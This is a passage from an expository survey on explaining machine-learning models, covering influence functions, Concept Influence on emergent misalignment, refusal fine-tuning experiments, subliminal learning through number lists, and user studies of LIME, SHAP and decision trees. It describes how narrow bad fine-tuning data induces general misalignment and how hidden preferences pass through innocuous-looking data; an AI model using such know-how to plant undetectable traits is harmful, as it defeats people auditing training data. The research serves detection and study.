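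Removing a pattern from the training data usually destroyed the model's ability to handle it. In the largest model, accuracy fell from 86% to 54% for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, and from 58.7% to 44.5% for word order in questions. The exception was the rule for which quantifiers can follow "there are", on which the larger models still scored above chance. The researchers think their filter missed some examples of this pattern, which is also easy to learn.

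Facts were harder to isolate. The researchers removed sentences that mention both entities of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mention only one of them if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points for the model trained on Common Corpus and 3.2 for another trained on Wikipedia.

The Wikipedia model lost 261 of the 3,221 facts that its training text covered adequately. A net fall of 3.2 points is about 103 facts, so if both figures use the same criterion, the model must have gone from wrong to right on nearly 160 others. One reason may be that the deletions removed competing answers. For example, the model could correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic once Warsaw was no longer a competing answer. But the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the 261 losses may also be random differences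 between two training runs.

For questions that only the full model answered correctly, the researchers then ranked about 5 million training sentences by

influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence

This subtraction should cancel everything the two sentences have in common. The table gives the precision of the best of three influence methods in the largest models. Precision is the share of the top ten that contained the removed property.

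| Removed property | Example of a test pair | Best precision | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 86% | lower |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about equal |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
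| Facts, Common Corpus | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is in Germany" | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | as above | 26% | lower |

Even the figures for facts are far above chance, since very few of the 5 million sentences mention both entities. These figures also understate how much of the removed text the scores recovered, because a sentence counted as a hit only if it named both entities, and the researchers had also removed many sentences that named just one.

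The comparison with BM25 keyword search depends heavily on the subtraction. For reflexives, everything cancels except "himself" and "herself", so keyword search returns sentences containing the right pronoun. For the fact about Paris, "Paris" cancels and only the countries remain, so any sentence about France scores well whether or not it mentions Paris. When the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, keyword search did much better on facts. Keyword search's lower precision in the table is therefore no reason to prefer influence scores for tracing facts.

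Someone investigating a real answer often has no matching incorrect sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results for facts, quantifiers and word order in questions, but it wasn't enough for reflexives and words that need a negation.

Sindlinger and colleagues also examined the sentences that lacked the removed property. For grammar, most of these were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences according to K-FAC named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. A sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France can still make "Paris" a more likely answer in general.

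Some of these sentences probably rank high because of how the method scales gradients. About 22% had no verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). Chang and colleagues found that scaling all gradients to the same length prevents long passages from dominating. But this scaling also gives more weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

### Influence on a trait

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. The most fundamental reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily bring a corresponding change in its behaviour. The loss on one text is also a crude measure of a trait such as flattery, which can be worded in many ways.

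Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore measure the effect on an internal direction v that represents the trait. If a is the model's representation of a test text at some layer, the score estimates how training on an example would change v · a:

change in concept ≈ ∇(v · a) · H⁻¹ g

They also tested two shortcuts that need no gradients. The vector filter multiplies v by the training example's representation. The projection difference starts with that product and subtracts the corresponding product for the answer the model would have given anyway. Suppose an example's response scores 0.8 on an "evil" direction and the model's own answer scores 0.7. The vector filter gives 0.8, but the projection difference gives only 0.1, because training on the example would teach the model little new.

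The main test used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets: offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty maths solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking, and fine-tuned again. A language model then rated the answers for evil or flattery from 0 to 100.

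Removing the top examples made the models less evil, and training only on those examples made them more evil. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while training on a small subset chosen by influence gave a score about ten times as high. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Because the researchers retrained the models, these results are much stronger evidence than a list of plausible examples, at least for datasets in which half the examples are harmful.

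To see why the methods differed, the researchers grouped influential examples by the sparse autoencoder features they activated. One prompt asked how to get revenge, and the model's violent answer also mentioned identity checks and free speech. For this answer, the examples found by ordinary influence functions activated features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while those found by Concept Influence activated features for slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. However, the researchers had chosen v to target evil. The method can find examples connected with a trait that an investigator already suspects, but it can't identify which trait to investigate.

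Concept Influence is also no faster than influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, 142 for the projection difference and 57 for the vector filter. The two faster methods did well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but the vector filter could fail completely on the maths mistakes, which don't look evil.

On a real collection of conversations, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole collection raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning it on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. The gain in safety is small, since 2.3 and 0.8 are both very low on a scale of 100. It is more striking that 5% of the data improved instruction following as much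 as the whole collection did.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions correctly predict the effect of giving training examples much more or less weight. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied how often each declined to answer questions that nobody can answer, such as when AI will take over the world.

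The researchers used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage declining, which they called helpful, and the 2.5% that should most discourage it, which they called harmful. One helpful example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response explaining that she is fictional. The researchers deleted the selected examples, counted them twice, or rewrote only their responses, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

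Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce the expected pattern either. Rewriting the responses so that they declined made the models decline more often, and rewriting them so that they answered made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B's refusals of dangerous requests. The table shows the model's scores on harmful requests from the WildJailbreak test, where a higher score means safer behavior. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 0.792.

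| Change | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count twice | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Counting helpful examples twice slightly lowered the score, although it should have raised it. Deleting them also lowered it slightly, as expected. Rewriting responses as refusals worked best on the examples chosen by influence, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. When the researchers rewrote the helpful examples this way, the model's score on XSTest, which checks for such excessive caution, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting random examples as compliance hurt performance on WildJailbreak almost as much as rewriting the helpful ones, and more than rewriting the harmful ones, so the choice of examples mattered much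 less here than the new responses.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores identify good places to intervene even when reweighting does little. Their analysis of the abstention examples supports this, since both the helpful and the harmful ones had stronger internal signs of being unanswerable than the average example. The scores therefore seem to identify examples about the right subject more reliably than they predict whether those examples encourage or discourage the behaviour. Redundancy among the examples may also help explain why reweighting does little. Deleting a top-ranked example may therefore not change the model.

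### Traits that the text does not show

A reader can hope to recognise a relevant text in all these cases, but not in subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) how Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the cat.

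Later work partly explains how the numbers carry the preference. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the few positions where the teacher would choose a different digit than a model without the preference would. The effect disappeared when they excluded these positions from training. Zur and colleagues proposed that models entangle unrelated tokens, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a number such as "087" more likely.

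Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how the student is trained. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight table W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

B and A are narrow tables that share an inner dimension r, called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both weakened at higher and lower ranks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

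The instructions that precede a conversation also affected the results. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers mentioned wolves. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the share was 50.4% when the researchers tested Qwen with the same standard instructions used in training, but 12.9% when they left those instructions out of the test. When the instructions called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the share reached 97.9% at rank 8.

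Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of LoRA. Their experiments support this for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues had found the strongest and most consistent effects when they fine-tuned GPT models through OpenAI's service, whose training method isn't public. Many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA, so subliminal learning could matter in practice even if it is an artifact of LoRA.

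Suppose an investigator wants to know why the student prefers wolves, and an influence method ranks the number lists highest. The ranking would be correct, but the investigator would probably dismiss the lists as noise, like the podcast advertisement for Cadillac. A keyword search for "wolf" would find nothing in the fine-tuning data. A test that counts a text as relevant only if it visibly contains the trait would also mark the correct result wrong.

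It is just as easy to make the reverse error. If the pretraining data includes a story about wolves, an investigator may mistake it for the cause, even though the student had already been trained on it before fine-tuning and didn't yet have the preference. Reading the texts can't settle which explanation is right, but the investigator could fine-tune the original model again, with the same settings, on numbers from a teacher that wasn't instructed to love wolves. If the new model lacks the preference, the first teacher's instruction was the cause, even though no single list of numbers shows it.

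## What readers must know to use these explanations

Most of these explanations require some knowledge of both machine learning and the subject matter, but some require knowledge of only one. For example, if training on a list of numbers gave a model its preference for wolves, an investigator who knows about wolves but not machine learning may dismiss the list as noise.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, make this dependence part of their definition:

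Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

Transparency here means readable information about a model, such as its coefficients or a drawing of a decision tree. The vertical bar means "given", as in probability theory, but the equation can't be used to calculate anything. It expresses the idea that people understand a model by reasoning about this information using what they already know, so the same information can explain a model to one person but not to another.

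Sokol and Flach consider an explanation successful only if it leads to understanding, which they would check by asking questions, as teachers do. Someone who has only memorised an explanation can repeat it but can't apply it to a related problem.

How much a person needs to understand depends on the purpose. Sokol and Flach distinguish knowing that a switch turns on a light from knowing how the electrical circuit works. Knowing what the switch does is enough to use it, but understanding the circuit also helps with other circuits. An applicant who knows that clearing a debt raises the loan score by 0.1 can act on that alone. An engineer who wants to change the loan model has to know that it multiplies income by postcode.

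### Knowledge of the subject and of machine learning

According to Sokol and Flach, a person must know about feature scaling, the effect of correlations and the meaning of coefficients to understand a linear model. Suppose a surrogate for a lender's model has a coefficient of 0.00002 per euro of income and 0.01 per year of age. The age coefficient is 500 times the income coefficient, but if applicants' incomes typically differ by €20,000 and their ages by ten years, income typically changes the score by 0.4 and age by only 0.1. If income and savings are strongly correlated, a fitting program can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of fidelity, so a small coefficient for savings doesn't show that the lender's model ignores savings.

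Subject knowledge helps people judge whether a model should be using a feature at all. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained models to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The most important features were always zip codes (US postcodes). The researchers removed these before showing the models to anyone, partly because people who didn't know the districts couldn't have applied their expertise. They also noted that zip codes correlate strongly with race, so using them to value homes for tax purposes raised concerns about discrimination. Readers would have to know this already, because a model's coefficients don't show it.

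Domain knowledge and machine-learning knowledge lead readers to ask different questions about a cluster. Suppose a cluster contains chest X-rays of patients who were lying down. A radiologist might recognise the position and know that hospitals often X-ray their sickest patients in bed, so the cluster could be an indirect sign of severe illness. A machine-learning engineer might not recognise the position, but would ask whether the cluster reappears with another random seed and whether removing it changes the predictions.

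An influential training example can also mislead a reader who understands only the subject or only the explanation method. For a refused loan, the top-ranked training record might belong to a customer with a similar income who defaulted in 2009. A banker would remember the financial crisis and might doubt that this default is relevant to today's applicants. But the banker might not know to check what a positive score means, or whether the ranking would stay the same if the lender retrained the model.

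*Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) also points out that feature attributions can show that a feature and the output are related, but users must explain why themselves. Laypeople may not know enough to do this, and some inputs, such as raw audio signals, are hard for anyone to interpret.

### Why decision trees mislead people

Readers seem to need little background knowledge to use a small decision tree. Sokol and Flach consider a drawing of one explanatory if people know how to follow its branches and what its features mean. As the tree grows, many people can no longer take in its structure, although they can still read every question. Sokol and Flach would then leave part of the reasoning to a program, which could search for a neighbouring leaf with a different prediction. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.5 or more and refuses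 an applicant with high income, postcode 0 and a debt. In a tree that reproduces the loan model exactly, the neighbouring leaf is for the same kind of applicant without debt, whom the lender approves. The program would report only the difference in debt, however large the tree was.

Even small trees can mislead. Sokol and Flach cite Bell and colleagues' finding that people without technical expertise tend to think the feature in the first question, at the tree's root, is the most important. This can be wrong. In the loan model, debt changes a score by only 0.1, while income changes it by at least 0.4. Yet two different six-leaf trees can reproduce the model's scores, one starting with income and the other with debt.

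An ordinary tree-fitting program would start with income here, but it can start with a weak feature if the strong ones matter only in combination. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the score when input A is 1, and 0.4 when exactly one of inputs B and C is 1. If all combinations are equally common, testing B or C alone doesn't reduce the error, so the program tests A first.

Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The first group saw models that predict which students will fail, and the second saw models that predict house prices. Each person used two of four systems: a random forest with no further explanation, the same forest with SHAP charts, a decision tree, and a linear regression with its formula. For each system, they predicted the output for one student or house and named the feature that most affected the model's predictions overall.

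People did worst at naming the most important feature when they had the decision tree. They often picked the feature at the root or one at the bottom, although the introduction to each system described how important the features were. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people mistakenly thought the task was about the particular student or house in front of them. Some of those who picked a feature near the bottom may have been answering for that one case.

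Overall, people did no better with the tree and the linear regression than with the two black boxes. Bell and colleagues think the extra information overwhelmed some of them. In the education study, people found the system confusing in 41 of 77 cases (53%) with the linear formula, 35 of 91 (38%) with SHAP charts, 22 of 83 (27%) with the tree, and 14 of 69 (20%) with the unexplained forest. Because the researchers assigned the systems at random, what people saw probably caused these differences. Confused people also made worse predictions, except with the unexplained forest, but this is weaker evidence of overload because people who find such tasks hard may both feel confused and make more mistakes.

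These results complicate Rudin's advice to use interpretable models. Small decision trees, which Beckh and colleagues call self-explanatory, may be clear only to people who have learned to read them.

### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations help people notice a flaw in a classifier. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, with snow behind every wolf and none behind the huskies. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

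| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but these readers were unusually well prepared. All had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them because the experiment requires some familiarity with spurious correlations, patterns in the training data that have no real connection with the model's task. The students also had the subject knowledge they needed, since everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf. Both mistakes were clues to the flaw, and 12 students had mentioned the background before seeing any explanation. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change may come from the second look.

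In the first of two other experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people recruited online, who weren't machine-learning experts, to compare two versions of the classifier for posts about atheism and Christianity. The original was 94% accurate on newsgroup posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about religion. The second version, for which the researchers had removed many irrelevant words from the training data, was 88.6% accurate on the newsgroup posts and 69.0% accurate on the web pages. After seeing explanations of a few predictions from each, most people chose the second version, even though it was less accurate on the newsgroup posts.

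In the second experiment, people marked irrelevant words in the worse classifier's explanations, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, it was much more accurate on the web pages. People also largely agreed on what to remove. With the better way of choosing examples, they deleted about 200 words on average, and 174 words were each deleted by at least half of the people.

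These people only had to know which words relate to religion. The researchers had already supplied the machine-learning knowledge by deciding that irrelevant words were the problem and retraining without them was the solution.

### Flaws that nobody suspects

Developers usually don't know what flaw to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting flaws in image classifiers. They added a spurious signal (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to other images and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model flawed if this happened in more than 85% of cases, and sound if it happened in less than 10% for every signal and class.

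The researchers then asked 200 people to assess a classifier of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of two randomly chosen groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, a ranking of the training images by influence, TCAV scores or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

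| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV may have made people slightly more cautious, since the median for the flawed model was 3 instead of 4, though a 3 doesn't amount to rejecting the model. With influence rankings, every median was 3, so the rankings didn't help people tell the models apart.

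A warning matters partly because users of these methods must already suspect the tag to run the right test. A heatmap can highlight a tag only if the image contains one, and TCAV can score a tag only if someone defines "tag" as a concept. An influence ranking is most useful for finding the flaw when the user starts from an image with the tag.

Heatmaps can also cause false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues added a tag to images of dogs and compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity with four methods was between 0.71 and 0.88 for flawed models and between 0.73 and 0.81 for sound models, which hardly responded to the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. A better test is to add the tag to other images and check whether the predictions change, which is how the researchers classified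 their models.

Adebayo and colleagues also cite five earlier papers, including one by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, as evidence that practitioners and researchers struggle to find such flaws with explanations. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some kinds of explanation may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare how well they do so. However, a measurable difference between explanations of flawed and sound models may not help someone who has only one model.

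### Predicting what a model will do

Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict a model's outputs. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can do this. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested 32 undergraduates on two models. All of the students had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model predicted whether film reviews were positive, and the other whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

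In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In a second test, they predicted how the model would respond to altered inputs. The models were right on half of the test inputs, so a student who always gave the correct answer would score only 50%.

Besides LIME, the researchers tested anchors (rules under which the prediction rarely changes) and prototypes (similar known cases to compare with the input). A fourth method showed a series of edits that would reverse the prediction, and a fifth combined all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both models.

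| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits that reverse the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two largest gains, 11.3 points for LIME and 9.5 for prototypes, were statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass that test by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The study was too small to rule out moderate gains in the other comparisons, since most margins of error were around nine points or more.

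LIME's gain on the income data is plausible because every record has the same features. A person who learns from one explanation that education matters can apply this to the next record. Film reviews often use different words, so a list of important words from one review may not help with another.

The students' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They rated the combination among the best, but it produced no clear improvement. Hase and Bansal found no sign that ratings predicted how much an explanation helped with altered inputs. People who feel they understand a model should therefore test themselves on new cases before relying on that feeling.

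### Mistaking the model for the world

Experts can also misread explanations. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* examined more than 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used one of the methods, 109 of them in leading journals. Of the 150, 42% treated the explanations as information about the data instead of the model, claiming, for example, that a feature had a positive effect on the outcome or mattered more than another. One paper claimed that SHAP had revealed what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and another recommended SHAP with a machine-learning model as an alternative to ordinary regression.

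Readers can misread the sign of a Shapley value even when the model is perfect. Suppose each extra point in a guest's rating of the staff raises overall satisfaction by 2 points, and the average rating is 7. A guest who rates the staff 5 gets a Shapley value of 2 × (5 − 7) = −4 for that feature. The value is negative because this guest's rating is below average, but a hotel manager who takes the minus sign for the effect of good staff would conclude that better staff make guests less satisfied.

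In simulated data where the true relationships were linear and known, SHAP and LIME often got the signs of the effects wrong, and the results got worse as the number of features grew. This happened even when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

One remedy for SHAP is to divide each SHAP value by the difference between the feature and its average. In the hotel example, dividing the SHAP value of −4 by the difference of −2 gives the correct effect of 2. But the division is impossible for a guest who gives exactly the average rating, because the difference is zero, and it can't correct errors in the model. The researchers found that such remedies helped but didn't solve the problem. Like Oh and Jin, they advise using explanations only to suggest hypotheses.

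Many of the people who made this mistake presumably knew a lot about hotels, customers or markets. Subject knowledge may even make the error harder to notice, because an expert can often think of a reason a surprising result might be true.

### Language models as readers

A language model might help with this problem, since its training text covers most subjects as well as machine learning. Researchers already use language models to name clusters. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested whether language models use explanations when predicting another model's behaviour. They gave a language model a description of a classification task and, in most versions of the test, examples of a classifier's predictions and explanations of them. The language model then had to predict the classifier's answers for new texts, such as biographies, film reviews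 and news.

The explanations were lists of concepts, LIME attributions or written justifications. They improved the predictions only slightly for three of the four language models and worsened them for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. Even without explanations, the language models matched the classifier on more than 70% of texts in several datasets, given only the task and the class names.

The researchers had again chosen texts so that the classifier was right on half of them. A language model that always gave the correct answer would therefore match the classifier on 50 texts out of 100. To match it on 70, a model must share at least 20 of the classifier's 50 mistakes. It can do this without knowing anything about the classifier if some texts mislead both.

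On IMDB film reviews, the language models gave the correct answer nearly every time, with or without explanations, so they could match the classifier on only about half of the reviews. They seem to have solved the task themselves instead of predicting what the classifier would do. Telling a language model to simulate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference to the average score. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method gave a concept that supported the class "dentist", described by words such as "D.D.S." (an American dental degree) and "teeth". Another gave a concept that counted against "dentist", described by words such as "Professor" and "Faculty". The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

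The language models in Poché and colleagues' study seem to have made some use of the explanations. The clearest gains came in recognising emotions, where classes such as anger and annoyance are hard to tell apart and general knowledge helps less. The models were fairly small, so larger ones might make better use of explanations.

Researchers can replace class names with labels such as "Class_0" to stop a language model from using what it already knows. But an explanation can then help just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues showed this with an explanation that named the predicted class, for example "surgeon" for Class_0. They designed it to contain no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every other concept method.

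*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, had already warned that if a model usually answers correctly, an explanation can help people predict its answers even if the method that produced it had no information about the model's internals. The benchmark therefore uses test questions that differ from the examples, so that predicting the answers requires more than interpolating between those examples.

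A language model can supply background knowledge, but its user needs to know whether the model's interpretation comes from the explanation or from its training. One check is to remove the explanation, or replace it with one from an unrelated model, and ask again. If the interpretation stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the explanation. The user must also check the language model's claims. In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra found most of the planted flaws, but Liu and Yang needed a separate program and data from later patients to find out which of its other claims were true.

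Another approach is to build background knowledge into the model or the explanation. Beckh and colleagues describe neural networks in which each neuron represents a known gene or gene function, which makes them easier for a biologist to read. They also describe training part of an image classifier to represent concepts chosen in advance, such as "aeroplane" and "person". Building in knowledge spares readers some guesswork, but the designers must know which concepts will matter. If a classifier relies on a hospital tag and the designers didn't include that tag among the concepts, users may still miss the flaw.
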